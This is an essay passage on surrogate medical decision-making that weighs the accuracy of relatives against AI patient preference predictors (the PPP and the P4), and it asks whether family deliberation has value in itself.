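# The value of family deliberation when AI can predict what a patient would choose

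## Deciding for patients who cannot decide, and predicting what they would want

In surrogate decision-making, someone makes medical decisions for a patient who cannot make them, for instance because of coma, dementia or a brain injury. This person, called the surrogate or proxy, is usually a relative. Relatives often misjudge what the patient would have wanted, and since 2007 bioethicists have proposed computer programs to estimate the patient's choice.

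*Ethical Complexities in Utilizing Artificial Intelligence for Surrogate Decision Making* (Blumenthal-Barby, Fletcher and colleagues, 2024) describes the kind of case such programs are for. Ms. P is in intensive care with respiratory failure and sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. She has been on a ventilator for almost a week, and her kidneys are about to fail. Low blood pressure and lack of oxygen have damaged her brain. Her children, who take turns at her bedside, must soon decide whether she should have dialysis, in which a machine does the work of the kidneys. They may later have to decide about a tracheostomy (a breathing tube through the neck) and a feeding tube. She is not close to recovering and may not recover at all. Her children take in what medical information they can and try to remember anything she said that could guide them.

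When children decide for a mother who cannot speak for herself, they are trying to find out what she would say if she could. They are also a family deciding together about one of its own. There is little reason to separate these two activities as long as nobody else is better placed to find out what she would say. If a program could predict her answer more reliably than her children could, we would have to separate them and ask whether the children's deliberation was good for anything besides finding the answer.

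### Who decides, and by what standard

The children may not just choose what they would prefer. Under American Medical Association guidance, physicians should first look for a surrogate the patient named, for example through a durable power of attorney for health care. If there is none, they should turn to a family member or other close associate, in keeping with local law. The surrogate must then apply one of two standards.

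A surrogate using substituted judgment should choose what the patient would have chosen if able. The evidence for this can be loose. The Association mentions the patient's views about how life should be lived, how she "constructed" her life story, and her attitudes toward sickness, suffering and particular procedures. Under the best-interests standard, the surrogate should choose what is best for the patient, considering pain, the likely benefit, the impairments that may result, and quality of life as the patient experiences it.

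A person who is still able to decide can also write an advance directive, which states treatment wishes or names a surrogate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Advance Directives and Substitute Decision-Making* gives the orthodox order in which these apply. A directive that contains instructions comes first. Without one, the surrogate uses substituted judgment, based on what people know of the patient's past decisions and values. If nobody knows the patient's values, or the patient never had the capacity to decide, the surrogate follows the patient's best interests. Ms. P's children are attempting substituted judgment when they go back over old conversations.

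The order rests on ranking respect for a patient's autonomy above concern for her welfare. Doctors must therefore defer to a capable patient even when they think her choice is bad for her. The orthodox view keeps this ranking after she loses capacity. Philosophers have contested that extension, above all for dementia, where a patient may have dreaded her present life in advance and yet seem to enjoy it now. The dispute is over whether her earlier wishes should govern at all, and predicting what she would want becomes relevant only if one accepts that they should.

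A 2026 article, *Paediatric Preference Prediction*, splits substituted judgment into a counterfactual question (what would this patient have decided in these circumstances if her capacity were intact?) and a normative claim (the right decision is the one that matches the answer). A predictor addresses the counterfactual question, but however accurate it becomes, it does not support the normative claim, let alone establish who should ask the question or act on the answer.

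In practice, the orthodox order often fails to settle the decision. Most people never write a directive, and the directives that exist often don't fit the situation. Relatives deciding on the patient's behalf match the patient's own stated choice in only about two thirds of hypothetical cases. Considering the patient's best interests may not settle the decision either. *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2026) points out that there is often no medically superior option, only a trade-off between, say, a longer life and a better one, and that the right trade-off depends on how the patient would weigh the two. Dialysis for Ms. P is plausibly such a case.

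### Predicting from people like the patient

A preference predictor is any algorithm that estimates which treatment an incapacitated patient would have chosen. The earliest version was a single rule, which Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler (2007) derived from survey findings about what most Americans want in *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* The rule predicts that a patient wants life-saving treatment if it offers at least a 1% chance that she will be able to reason, remember and communicate, and that she does not want it otherwise.

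To apply the rule to Ms. P, her doctors need only estimate her chance of recovering those abilities. The rule doesn't use anything her children know about her. Shalowitz and colleagues regarded it as a first draft and imagined a later version that would include personal characteristics. A clinician would enter, for example, that the patient is a 70-year-old Native American man with a PhD and severe Alzheimer's disease who has developed pneumonia, and the program would return the share of similar people who would want antibiotics.

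That successor became the Patient Preference Predictor (PPP). In 2010, Annette Rid and David Wendler argued that the standard approach serves patients and families badly. *Treatment Decision Making for Incapacitated Patients* (Rid and Wendler, 2014) then described how to build the PPP.

The work starts with a survey of roughly 110 to 130 questions, given to a representative sample of adults. Most questions are about the respondent's age, gender, education, religion, health, mood, attitudes to death, and experience of hospitals and of people who have lost capacity. A few are about general goals, such as whether to prolong life even at reduced quality. The core of the survey is a set of 10 to 20 scenarios in which the respondent has lost the ability to decide.

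Each scenario specifies five things:

- how impaired the patient is before treatment
- how burdensome and risky the treatment is
- what states it might lead to
- how likely each of those states is
- how long each would last

One scenario might describe a patient with no remaining cognitive function who could receive a burdensome treatment. The treatment has a good chance of restoring good health for a normal lifespan, a low chance of leading to some months in poor condition, and a slight chance of causing death. The alternative is palliative care and death. Respondents say whether they would want the treatment and how strongly. Rid and Wendler avoid asking about named procedures, such as gallbladder surgery, because they think people care mainly about a procedure's burdens and results.

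Statisticians would then model how the personal characteristics relate to the choices. To use the model, clinicians and relatives would enter the patient's characteristics and classify her situation under the same five headings. Rid and Wendler's example is a 57-year-old woman with a college education, unconscious after a head injury, with less than a 1% chance of being able to reason, remember and communicate again. The model would give the probability that a person like her would want treatment in circumstances like hers. Surrogates could also see from this how likely the prediction is to be wrong, and Rid and Wendler concede that seeing the number could make some of them more anxious.

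The family is still involved at this stage, because relatives supply much of the input, but they may get it wrong. A devout son may overstate how devout his mother was, and the prediction will then be based on his mistake. Rid and Wendler therefore have some hope that plain facts such as age and gender will provide much of the predictive power.

They would also use the PPP only when it is unclear both what the patient would want and which treatment would best serve her clinical interests. The one exception they consider is when some treatment is clearly best for her. A PPP might then serve as a check that she would not have strongly rejected it, but only compelling evidence that she would have should override her interests.

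### Predicting from the patient's own words

Critics of the PPP objected that it uses the wrong sort of evidence, because what other 57-year-old women would choose is not one of Ms. P's own reasons for choosing. In *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare*, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024) responded by proposing the P4, which would learn from information about the individual patient.

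In their own case, S, a married woman of 26, has been in a persistent vegetative state since a cardiac arrest six months earlier. She left no directive, and her husband and her parents disagree strongly about whether she would want tube feeding to continue. A PPP might predict that most young women of her background would refuse it, while a P4, using what S herself had written and done, might predict that she would probably have wanted it.

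The P4 would be a large language model, a program that has learned to produce text from a vast body of writing, which its developers then fine-tune: they train it further on a small specialised collection of text, so that it keeps its general command of language while its output takes on the character of that collection. For a P4 the collection is about one person. Earp and colleagues list several possible sources, which developers could combine:

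- the patient's e-mails, blog posts and social media, together with past treatment decisions in her health records
- her answers, while she still had capacity, to questions about hypothetical treatments
- her choices in experiments, perhaps built as a game on a phone, that force trade-offs between things she values
- answers about her from relatives and friends, most likely collected after she has lost capacity
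- any of these, added to a base model that has already learned from population surveys or records, so that the P4 absorbs the PPP

Some of this material deserves more weight than the rest. Developers could make a medical questionnaire count for more than a shopping history by training the model on it more times.

When relatives answer questions about the patient and an algorithm weighs their answers, the prediction draws on what the family knows, but the relatives don't have to deliberate together, hear each other out or reconsider their views. If a family contributes only information about the patient, nothing is lost by leaving out the deliberation.

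A P4 would also give more than a single probability. It would predict which treatment the patient would prefer and how she would want others to make the decision, including how far she would want her family involved. It would also estimate how certain she is of these preferences and how strong they are, so one could ask whether she cares more about getting the right treatment or about who chooses it.

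Neither the PPP nor the P4 is in ordinary clinical use. Earp and colleagues wrote in April 2026 that they were still working on a detailed prototype. Another group had already built a preliminary P4-like system with somewhat different methods, and reported that it was at least as accurate as the usual estimates for relatives. Researchers measure accuracy by asking people with decision-making capacity what they would choose in hypothetical scenarios, then counting how often a relative or a program gives the same answer. They use this method because the patient whose choice is at issue cannot confirm a prediction. She may die, and if she recovers, the experience may have changed her mind.

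### Advice, default, decision

Both tools began as aids to surrogates. *Use of a Patient Preference Predictor to Help Make Medical Decisions* (2014), the companion to Rid and Wendler's design paper, places the PPP within shared decision-making by surrogates and clinicians. Under the design paper's proposal, surrogates keep their legal right to make the final decision. Earp and colleagues want use of the P4 to be voluntary wherever possible. They think relatives with legal authority should determine its role, unless the patient left binding instructions.

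The idea of replacing the family with a predictor has nonetheless been discussed from the start. Shalowitz and colleagues listed it in 2007 as the "more radical" option, and Earp and colleagues cite a 2020 paper in which Hubbard and Greenblum argued that predictors should supplant the family if they prove more accurate and less biased. The degree of delegation matters a great deal, and a variant of the case from the editorial can illustrate three degrees. In this variant, the children do not believe that dialysis will benefit their mother, but the program predicts that she would want it.

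In **advisory use**, the doctors tell the children about the prediction, and the children decide. They may give it a lot of weight or none.

In **default use**, the doctors plan for dialysis and go ahead unless the children object. Howard, Rivlin and colleagues (2022), in *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors*, call this a "soft" default. They think it helps surrogates who have no idea what the patient would choose, while still letting a surrogate who is confident of knowing better say so. Defaults differ in strength. If the eldest daughter can cancel the plan just by objecting, the prediction works almost like advice, but if the children must first produce evidence that the program is wrong about the patient, they have almost no say.

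In **decisive use**, Ms. P gets dialysis whatever her children think.

Blumenthal-Barby and colleagues expect that clinicians could come to treat a prediction as binding even if it is only advice under hospital policy.

### Three ways a procedure can matter

Shalowitz and colleagues observed that four considerations had always seemed to favour relatives as decision-makers: respect for the family, the effect on the family, respect for the patient's treatment preferences, and respect for her preferences about who decides. If doctors can use an accurate predictor to follow her treatment preferences, the case for relatives must rest on the other three considerations, which do not all support it in the same way.

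A procedure can matter because it produces good results. People have trusted relatives to decide largely because relatives know the patient, and that reason holds only until something else predicts the patient's choice better. But the results also include the effects of deciding on the relatives themselves. It may comfort Ms. P's children or trouble them long afterwards. Shalowitz and colleagues found that the few studies then available did not show whether making such decisions was, overall, a benefit or a burden.

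A procedure can also matter because the patient wanted it. Ms. P may have cared less about dialysis than about having her children make the choice. Philosophers call this a process preference. Honouring it rests on the same respect for autonomy that supports substituted judgment, so anyone who accepts substituted judgment has a reason to honour it, even if that makes the treatment decision somewhat less accurate. Many patients will have no such preference, but a P4 could in principle detect it in those who do. The program might predict that Ms. P would choose dialysis and also that she would want her children's decision to stand if they refused it, in which case deferring to the program would mean setting aside its prediction about treatment.

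Finally, a procedure might be valuable in itself. On this view, the children ought to deliberate about their mother even if she never cared who decided, and even if deliberating does them no good. This claim is much harder to establish than the others, because one has to show that deliberation has value apart from its good results and the patient's wishes. If such value exists, it most likely lies in the relationship between the patient and those who decide. In that case, the same steps would not have this value if a stranger or a machine carried them out.

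Procedural value is any value a way of deciding has apart from the quality of the decisions it produces. It covers the patient's wish to have her family decide, any value in the deliberation itself, and effects on the family that do not depend on which treatment they choose.

### The equal-accuracy test

The equal-accuracy test is a way to find out whether family deliberation has procedural value. We imagine replacing the deliberation with an equally accurate predictor and ask whether anything would be lost.

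A program that is "just as accurate" as the family on average can still lead to very different results. Suppose that each matches the patient's choice in 70 cases out of 100, where the only options are to treat or not to treat. If both are wrong about the same 30 patients, replacing the family with the program changes nobody's treatment. If they are wrong about entirely different patients, they disagree about 60, and replacing the family gives 30 patients what they would have chosen and takes it away from 30 others. Some errors are also worse than others. Doctors can stop dialysis that Ms. P would have refused, but if they withhold dialysis that she would have wanted, she may well die. The test therefore works best in a stricter form, in which the program gives the same answer that the family would have reached.

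Suppose Ms. P's children would have talked for two evenings and then declined dialysis on her behalf. On the first evening, the program predicts that she would decline it. The doctors act on the prediction, and she receives the same care she would have received anyway.

Many familiar objections to predictors no longer apply. Blumenthal-Barby and colleagues imagine that Ms. P pretended to be happy around her friends, so her old Facebook posts would mislead a program about how she had been living. This is a serious worry about accuracy, but it doesn't apply in this version of the case because the program gave the same answer her children would have given.

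Other objections remain. If Ms. P had wanted her children to decide, the doctors have disregarded her wish. The children have not acted in solidarity, which here would have meant standing by her and one another and sharing the burden of the decision. A son who favoured dialysis has had no chance to argue for it, and may find the outcome harder to accept than if he had argued and lost. The decision may also have belonged to the children, in which case the doctors lacked the legitimacy to act on a prediction alone, even a correct one.

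The test can also favor the program. Rid and Wendler report that one of patients' main goals for these decisions is to reduce the burden on their families. If Ms. P felt like that, the program has spared her children two terrible evenings, and she would have been glad of it. The apparent losses are also open to doubt, because people find it hard to imagine a program that really is as good as their own family. Some of their unease about the case may be doubt about the prediction, which the test asked them to put aside.

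The case as described involves decisive use. Under default use, the children would keep their two evenings if one of them objected or asked for time. Under advisory use, they would keep the evenings either way, and would know the program's prediction before the first one.

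## How often families and predictors get the patient's choice right

The equal-accuracy test assumes that a program could predict what Ms. P would choose as accurately as her children can. Almost all the data on this come from people who can still speak for themselves.

### Asking people who can still answer

In a typical study, a wife imagines that a stroke has left her in a coma and on a breathing machine, and that after a few months her doctor thinks she is unlikely to wake up. She says whether she would want the doctor to try to restart her heart if it stopped. Her husband predicts her answer without consulting her. Shalowitz and colleagues describe a scenario much like this one from a study they reviewed.

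Earp and colleagues point out that predictions are hard to check in the patients who need them because those patients lack capacity, and that the same difficulty applies to every other tool, person and decision standard. Their suggestion that comes closest to a direct test is to study people who are about to lose capacity, or who turn out afterwards to have been close to losing it. Researchers would make the prediction from older data, then compare it with what the person said shortly before the loss and, where possible, after recovering.

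A project at Harborview, a hospital in Seattle, has the same limit. According to the news article *Should an AI copy of you help decide if you live or die?*, its developer can confirm that a prediction was right only if the patient survives and is able to say so. This sample is skewed because it leaves out patients for whom treatment turned out badly, so a program that always predicted "treat" would probably seem more accurate than it is. The project aims to be right about two thirds of the time, which is roughly how often relatives are right already.

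Scenario scores may also misstate how well relatives predict a patient's choice at a real bedside. Shalowitz and colleagues suspect that the scores are too high, because frightened and grieving people reason less clearly and may struggle with the medical facts. But the scores could also be too low, since Ms. P's children have watched her all week and know far more about her situation than a few lines of text would tell them. *Patient preference predictors revisited* (2025) similarly criticizes existing predictive models, in its discussion of neuro-intensive care, for leaving out the setting, the passage of time and the patient's relationships.

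It is also unclear how many relatives are trying to predict the patient's choice. *Prediction of life-story narrative for end-of-life surrogate's decision-making is inadequate* (2019) cites a study in which 78% of surrogates, mainly white and educated American women, focused more on the patient's well-being than on the patient's preferences. It also cites a review that found higher accuracy when researchers told relatives to use substituted judgment. Some of the error in these studies may therefore come from relatives judging what would be good for the patient instead of what the patient would choose.

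### What relatives score

In 2006, Shalowitz and colleagues reviewed the 16 studies in English that had used this method. The studies covered 151 scenarios, 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates, and 19,526 paired answers. Surrogates correctly predicted the patient's choice about 68% of the time. Surrogates whom the patients had picked themselves were no more accurate than next of kin, and talking about the patient's wishes beforehand did not improve accuracy. In several studies, physicians did worse than surrogates.

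A year later, the same researchers tested their 1% rule on those scenarios from the review that had usable data. The rule gives everyone in a scenario the same answer, so its score is the share of participants who gave that answer. If 80% of participants would refuse resuscitation in a permanent coma and the rule predicts refusal, it scores 80%. Many scenarios described the patient's chances only in words, so the researchers chose to count gloomy descriptions as predictions of refusal and hopeful ones as predictions of consent.

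The rule was right in 78.5% of cases and the surrogates in 78.4%. Both figures are well above 68%, probably because the usable scenarios were easier, with familiar conditions and treatments such as coma and resuscitation. In those scenarios, surrogates who knew the patient were no more accurate overall than a rule based on what most Americans want. But when the rule follows the majority, it is wrong about everyone in the minority, such as a patient who would want treatment even in a coma. A daughter who knows her father would want this would predict his choice correctly, but surrogates may offset such gains by wrongly expecting more typical patients to have unusual wishes.

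None of this research tested deliberation, because each surrogate answered alone. Frey, Hertwig and Herzog (2014) compared individual relatives with whole families in *Surrogate Decision Making*. They recruited 64 families in Switzerland, 253 people in all, and randomly picked one person in each family to play the patient. In a separate room, the patient said whether she would want treatment in 24 scenarios, which combined eight states of health with three life-threatening complications. One question was whether she would want antibiotics for pneumonia if an accident had left her in a persistent vegetative state. Her relatives first predicted her answers individually. After a break, they discussed the questions together, for up to an hour and a half, and had to agree on a joint answer to each.

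A relative picked at random was right about the patient's choice 67% of the time, compared with 68% for the relative the patient would have chosen as surrogate and 70% for the one Swiss law would have assigned. Families were right 71% of the time after discussion, and taking a majority vote of the individual answers instead gave 72%. None of these differences was reliable, so discussion seems to add a few percentage points at best.

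Frey and colleagues had warned that pooling opinions helps only if people make different mistakes. If three relatives were each right 67% of the time and their errors were independent, their majority vote would be right about 75% of the time. The families, with about three surrogates each, were right 72% of the time. This suggests that relatives tend to get the same questions wrong, though the gap is too small to prove it.

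Relatives' accuracy varied widely between scenarios. They were right about 85% of the time in scenarios where more than two thirds of the patients wanted treatment, 70% where more than two thirds refused it, and 60% where there was no clear majority. In that last group, only families who pooled their views, by discussion or by vote, were clearly better than chance at distinguishing patients who wanted treatment from those who didn't. This is the best evidence that consulting several relatives improves accuracy, and it comes from the decisions where help matters most. It is weak evidence for deliberation, because voting without discussion worked as well.

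Relatives also tended to choose treatment when in doubt. The voting method avoided this tendency partly because of how the researchers handled ties, which occurred in 17% of the votes. In their more detailed calculation, accuracy was 71% when a tie counted as "no treatment" and 64% when it counted as "treatment". The tie-breaking rule thus affected accuracy more than the choice of whom in the family to ask.

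### Relatives who project their own wishes

Relatives who are unsure what the patient wants may fall back on what they would want for themselves. *Study Finds Dementia Influences Decisions About Life-Sustaining Treatment* (Pieters, 2026) describes a relevant experiment, published in *JAMA Network Open* in October 2026. Lauren Hersch Nicholas and her co-authors presented nearly 6,000 American adults with cases of seriously ill older people in hospital. They randomly varied whether the patient had an advance directive, what it requested, and whether a physician recommended treatment. Each participant considered one patient with dementia and one without. The table gives the share of cases in which participants recommended life-sustaining treatment.

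| Advance directive | Patient with dementia | Patient without dementia |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15.6% | 38.9% |
| Requests life-sustaining treatment | 41.0% | 66.3% |
| Requests comfort-focused care | 7.6% | 14.4% |

Directives clearly influenced participants' recommendations, but when a patient with dementia had asked in writing for life-sustaining treatment, participants still did not recommend it in 59% of cases. Participants who would want such treatment for themselves were more likely to recommend it for the patient, according to Psychiatric News' *Personal Values Affect Decisions About Life-Sustaining Care for Older Patients* (2026). An earlier paper, *How Do Surrogates Make Treatment Decisions for Patients with Dementia?* (Nicholas, Langa and colleagues, 2024), found that people's own preferences influenced their decisions when the patient's wishes were unclear. Participants in that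 study also chose life-extending treatment for patients without dementia who did not want it.

These participants were advising on strangers in short vignettes, so their answers cannot be compared directly with the accuracy scores of real relatives. Psychiatric News notes that the vignettes left out the patient's chance of survival and the severity of the dementia, and a participant who thought the treatment hopeless might reasonably have hesitated to recommend it. Still, the experiment makes it likely that many surrogate errors are systematic. If all three of Ms. P's children think that life on dialysis is not worth living, more discussion will not reveal that their mother disagreed.

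### What predictors score

*Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (Starke and colleagues, 2025) describes the best-documented machine-learning predictor so far, which Earp and colleagues welcomed as a first P4-like prototype. Starke and colleagues built three models from the answers of 1,811 Swiss participants in a large European survey of ageing. One used demographic facts, another used data that a hospital would probably have on record, and a personalised one used richer information about what the person cares about. They trained each model on four fifths of the participants, tested it on the remaining fifth, and repeated this until every fifth had served as the test.

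The models predicted whether a person would want cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR) if their heart and breathing stopped. The best average score was 70.6%, and all three models did better than the participants' own partners in this study. This comparison is more informative than most because the models and partners answered the same question about the same people. Scores from different studies are hard to compare because some questions are easier than others, as Shalowitz and colleagues' easy scenarios showed. But the test covered only one decision, and Frey's families scored about the same on a different and wider set of questions, so the models have no clear lead over families in general.

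People also misjudge how well CPR works. The Bottom Line's *Shared Decision Making in Resuscitation Decisions*, a summary of a 2025 trial, puts survival after cardiac arrest in hospital below 20%, with neurological damage in about 40%, and notes that patients often expect much better. Meier, Vilpert and colleagues, who used Swiss data from the same ageing survey, warn that a stated wish for CPR may therefore not reflect a person's real preference. A model trained on such answers may accurately predict choices that are based on a misunderstanding.

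There is less evidence about large language models. Cheng, Gonzalez and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Learn Patient Preferences?*, put their accuracy at about 70% for the choices of average patients, but consider it unclear whether they can predict what sets one patient apart from another. A test outside treatment decisions gives some reason to doubt that they can. In *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025), researchers gave language models 20 of a person's choices about which patient should receive a kidney and asked them to predict the same person's further choices. The examples brought little or no systematic improvement. A small neural network fitted to the same 20 choices was right 82% of the time, or 76% in a version that allowed for indecision, so the examples contained enough information to predict many of the person's other choices, but the language models failed to use it.

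The highest figures for P4s come from small or sparsely described tests. An August 2026 preprint reported 81.7% for a P4 trained on dilemmas, but tested it with only 12 pairs of participants. NUS Medicine's *P4 (Personalised Patient Preference Predictor)*, a project page from the National University of Singapore, reports 86.7% agreement between participants and an early prototype, but doesn't give the number of participants or the questions. Agreement is also easier to get than a correct prediction if people see the program's suggestion before they answer. Earp and colleagues are encouraged that language models reached 85% in simulating survey respondents after long interviews, but that figure is relative to how consistently the respondents repeated their own answers two weeks later. For example, if respondents had repeated 80% of their answers, the simulation would have matched 68%.

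There is good reason to think that a simple program can predict a patient's choice as accurately as a typical relative, but only suggestive evidence that a personalised program can do clearly better than a family.

### Whether there is an answer to get right

If people change their own answers within two weeks, the mismatches in the earlier figures do not always mean that the husband or the program misjudged the wife. Frey and colleagues note that treatment preferences change over time and with a person's health. In 2014 the bioethicist Scott Kim objected to the PPP on these grounds. He argued that a sizable minority of people may have no preference to predict, and that people's answers about future treatment are only 60 to 80% reliable, so nobody could validate a predictor beyond that level.

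The highest accuracy a predictor could reach depends on how the wavering is spread across people. Suppose people give the same answer on two occasions 80% of the time. If 60% of them never waver and the other 40% answer at random, with an equal chance of either answer, a perfect predictor will be right about all of the first group and half of the second, or 80% overall. If everyone wavers equally, each person gives their more usual answer about 89% of the time, and a perfect predictor will be right equally often. If people give the same answer twice only 60% of the time, the range is 60 to 72%, and the families in these studies may already be nearly as accurate as anyone could be.

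Kim's doubt matters even more for the surrogate's role. If Ms. P never had a settled view about dialysis, her children have no view to discover and a program has none to predict, but someone still has to decide. A program might return "58% likely to accept" because it lacks information about her or because she was herself nearly evenly divided. The number alone does not distinguish these cases, and more data would help only in the first.

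Even a firm preference may be the wrong thing to predict. Schwan, a critic of the P4, asked whether it should predict the choice a patient would make or the choice that best fits her values. Earp and colleagues answer that it should predict the latter. Their example is a patient who would have refused medication through a drip because of a morbid fear of needles. They do not think doctors should withhold the drip now that he is unconscious. They expect the two choices to be the same in most cases.

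This reply is sensible, but the accuracy studies all score predictions against stated choices, so a program that correctly recommended the drip would be scored as wrong. To score predictions against values instead, researchers would need somebody to judge what a person's values support, and there is no obvious way to check that judgment. The person could make it herself while she has capacity, after reflection and with good information. Later, people who know her would have to make it, and they might well have to argue about it. Deliberation could then improve accuracy in a sense that Frey's experiment did not measure, because the families there were trying to guess an answer that was already written down.

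### Reading the evidence or predicting from it

Marchegiani (2026), in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, raises a different objection to the P4, which is supposed to be both accurate and based on the patient's own values. Marchegiani argues that a language model trained on someone's messages and posts can meet both requirements only if that material contains evidence about the decision at hand, in which case the family could read that evidence themselves. Without such evidence, the model will rely on patterns from its general training and produce an answer that sounds like the patient but reflects people in general.

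She illustrates this with Alice, who is unconscious after a car crash and would be completely paralysed if she survived. If Alice had written to a close friend a month earlier that she could imagine nothing worse, a P4 would probably predict that she would refuse life support. Her family would learn more from the message than from the prediction, because they could see that it was recent and that she wrote it to someone she trusted during a serious conversation. If she had never written anything relevant, the P4 would still give an answer, worded just as confidently.

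The harder case has evidence on both sides. For most of her life, Alice belonged to a church that condemns withdrawing life support from paralysed people, and she often repeated its teaching. Lately she has told a friend that she doubts it, but she still repeats it to her family because she fears their judgment. A model that learns from frequency will tend to predict the view she expressed more often. Developers could give some sources more weight, but she made both sets of remarks in private conversations with people close to her. Predicting her choice requires understanding why she spoke differently to different people.

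Marchegiani would instead have a program search the patient's records and return the patient's own statements for and against treatment, each with its date, source and context. Relatives and clinicians would then weigh them. Marchegiani admits that this exposes more private material, including other people's messages, and may leave the family undecided. It also makes the family's deliberation central again, because the program supplies evidence without drawing a conclusion.

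Earp and colleagues think that a P4 could also give reasons for its predictions. In their example, it cites a 1990 e-mail in which a man named John wrote that he would never want to live on unable to communicate, as a friend's father did after a stroke. That would help only if John really wrote the e-mail. A search would find the e-mail itself, but Marchegiani points out that there is currently no reliable way to trace a fine-tuned model's output to a particular document.

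Her dilemma is strong against a P4 that learns from a person's general correspondence, but weaker when the evidence is many small choices. In *Who Gets the Kidney?*, none of a person's 20 choices stated how they would decide the next case, yet a simple model fitted to that person alone predicted it fairly well. A relative reading through the choices might not have seen the pattern. If Ms. P had once worked through a set of trade-offs between longer life, comfort and independence, a program could draw on her values even if she had never written them down for her children to read. She would have had to do the exercise while she was well, and someone willing to do that could also write an advance directive. However, the pattern in her choices might still apply in a situation the directive may not cover, such as dialysis after a week on a ventilator.

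### How much accuracy would justify displacing the family

When Earp and colleagues proposed the P4, they thought it would need to be only somewhat more accurate than relatives to be useful. Biller-Andorno and colleagues replied that a program used to challenge relatives or settle their disputes should be demonstrably more accurate than the relatives. Earp and colleagues now grant that the required accuracy is not self-evident, but add that a P4 only as accurate as relatives would still be faster, might ease the burden on them, and would help patients who have nobody. For patients who do have a family, the accuracy required depends on how much is lost when a program takes the decision away from the family.

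Take a family that is right in 70% of cases and a program that is right in 82%, about the level in the August 2026 preprint. The only options are to treat or not to treat, and the errors of the family and the program are independent. In 1,000 cases we should expect these numbers:

| | Program right | Program wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Family right | 574 | 126 |
| Family wrong | 246 | 54 |

The family and the program disagree in 372 of 1,000 cases, and the program is right in 246 of those, or about two thirds. Even a program that is 12 percentage points more accurate than families would be wrong in about one of every three disagreements.

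Let V be the value of a decision that matches what the patient would have chosen, and R the value lost each time the program displaces the family. If a hospital replaces the family with the program in every case, it gains 120 matching decisions per 1,000 and loses R 1,000 times, so the policy is worthwhile only if R is below 0.12V. If the hospital instead lets every family decide and overrides them only when the program disagrees, the gain is still 120V, because patients get the treatment the program picks either way. But the hospital now displaces only 372 families, so the policy is worthwhile if R is below about 0.32V.

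The second policy looks better partly because the calculation assumes that the other 628 families lose nothing. They might disagree if they learned that the hospital had accepted their decision only because it matched the program's. Being overridden after two evenings of painful discussion could also be worse for Ms. P's children than never having been asked. R may therefore be larger when the hospital overrides a family than when it never consults one.

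The family's and the program's errors are also unlikely to be independent. Decisions on which patients are evenly split are hard for both to predict, and a P4 that learns from relatives' descriptions of the patient will pick up some of their mistakes. Suppose that both are wrong in 120 cases out of 1,000 instead of 54, while the accuracy of each stays the same. They then disagree in only 240 cases, and the program is right in 180 of them, or three quarters. The limit for replacing the family everywhere remains 0.12V, because it depends only on the difference in accuracy. The limit for overriding the family only when the two disagree is 0.12V divided by the rate of disagreement, so it rises to 0.5V. It would be V if the program were wrong only where the family was wrong too, and 0.25V if they never made the same mistake.

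These results all depend on the 12-point gap, which has very little evidence behind it. If we use Starke's 70.6% for the program and keep 70% for the family, replacing the family is worthwhile only if R is below 0.006V. If their errors are independent, the program would be right in barely more than half of the disagreements, and overriding the family would be worthwhile only if R were below about 0.014V. With this better-documented figure, almost any value in having the family decide is enough to justify leaving the decision with them.

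The averages may also mislead in a particular case. Families do much better on some questions than on others, and a program's lead might come from the easy ones. The value of matching the patient's choice (V) also varies, since it is hard to see what a patient with no settled preference gains from a match. The value of the family making the decision (R) may be negative when the family finds the decision unbearable, and a program that is only as accurate as they are would then be an improvement.

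Whether we can compare R with V depends on whose loss R is. Some of it may be the patient's, if she wanted her children to decide, and she could have told us how much that mattered to her. Suppose someone had asked Ms. P, while she was well, how accurate a program would have to be before she preferred it to children who are right 70% of the time. If she had said 75%, losing their judgment would be a loss of 0.05V to her. If she had refused even a perfect program, the loss would be at least 0.3V.

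Her children's own losses are harder to measure on that scale. Someone would have to weigh a son's lasting distress against his mother's interest in getting the treatment she would have chosen, and under a strict reading of substituted judgment his distress should not count. If the decision belongs to the children by right, adding up the gains and losses does not settle the matter. A doctor may not force a treatment on a capable patient just because it would do her more good than refusing it would, and a hospital that overrode the children might wrong them in a similar way, however small R is.

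## Patients who want their family to decide

Suppose Ms. P once told her eldest daughter that if she became too ill to decide for herself, her three children should decide for her, because she trusted them. She said nothing about ventilators or dialysis. Years later, the hospital withholds dialysis because a program correctly predicts that she would decline it. She gets the care she would have chosen, but the doctors have ignored her only instruction, which was to let her children decide.

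Scott Kim raised this objection to the PPP in 2014, along with doubts about whether people have stable preferences to predict. He argued that many people, perhaps most, express their autonomy as much by entrusting decisions to those they love as by trying to control the decisions themselves. People also delegate in this way outside medicine. For example, a woman going abroad might ask her brother to sell her flat. If the estate agent sells it without his agreement, even at a price she would have accepted, the agent has gone against her wishes, because she left the sale to her brother.

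Ms. P's remark may have meant that she believed her children knew what she would want. She may instead have wanted them to use their own judgment about circumstances she couldn't foresee, or wanted her own family to support her through it. Her trust depended entirely on their accuracy only in the first case, where a better predictor would serve her purpose.

If the patient had signed a durable power of attorney naming her children, they would have a moral right to decide for her. Brock (1996), in *What Is the Moral Authority of Family Members to Act as Surrogates*, compares such a document to a will. It is evidence of whom she wanted, but it also gives them that right and obliges others to respect it. Similarly, a niece who inherits a house keeps it even if a program later shows that her uncle, had he thought longer, would have left it to someone else.

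A capable patient may also make poor choices about her own body. Brock thinks the same right should protect at least some poor choices of surrogate, and some poor decisions that the surrogate makes. On this view, a hospital may not replace Ms. P's daughter as decision-maker merely because a program would do better. But the daughter must follow any instructions in the document and act in good faith, and the law commonly forbids her to decide seriously against her mother's interests without clear evidence that her mother would have wanted it.

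Brock would give surrogates less freedom to make bad choices than patients have, because it is often less clear that the surrogate's choice is what the patient would want. This worry about accuracy has less force if Ms. P asked for her daughter's judgment and did not expect her to predict what Ms. P would choose.

The entrustment argument supports whomever the patient trusted, who may not be the next of kin. Brock retells a case from Hilde and James Nelson in which a man named his cousin as proxy because she was a lawyer, which deeply hurt his wife of 35 years. If entrustment determines who decides, the decision is the cousin's. The argument also doesn't always support deliberation. If Ms. P had appointed only her eldest daughter, the daughter could choose whether to listen to her siblings.

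### Which grounds depend on accuracy

Many patients don't appoint anyone, so the case for letting relatives decide usually needs other reasons as well. Brock lists six grounds for their authority.

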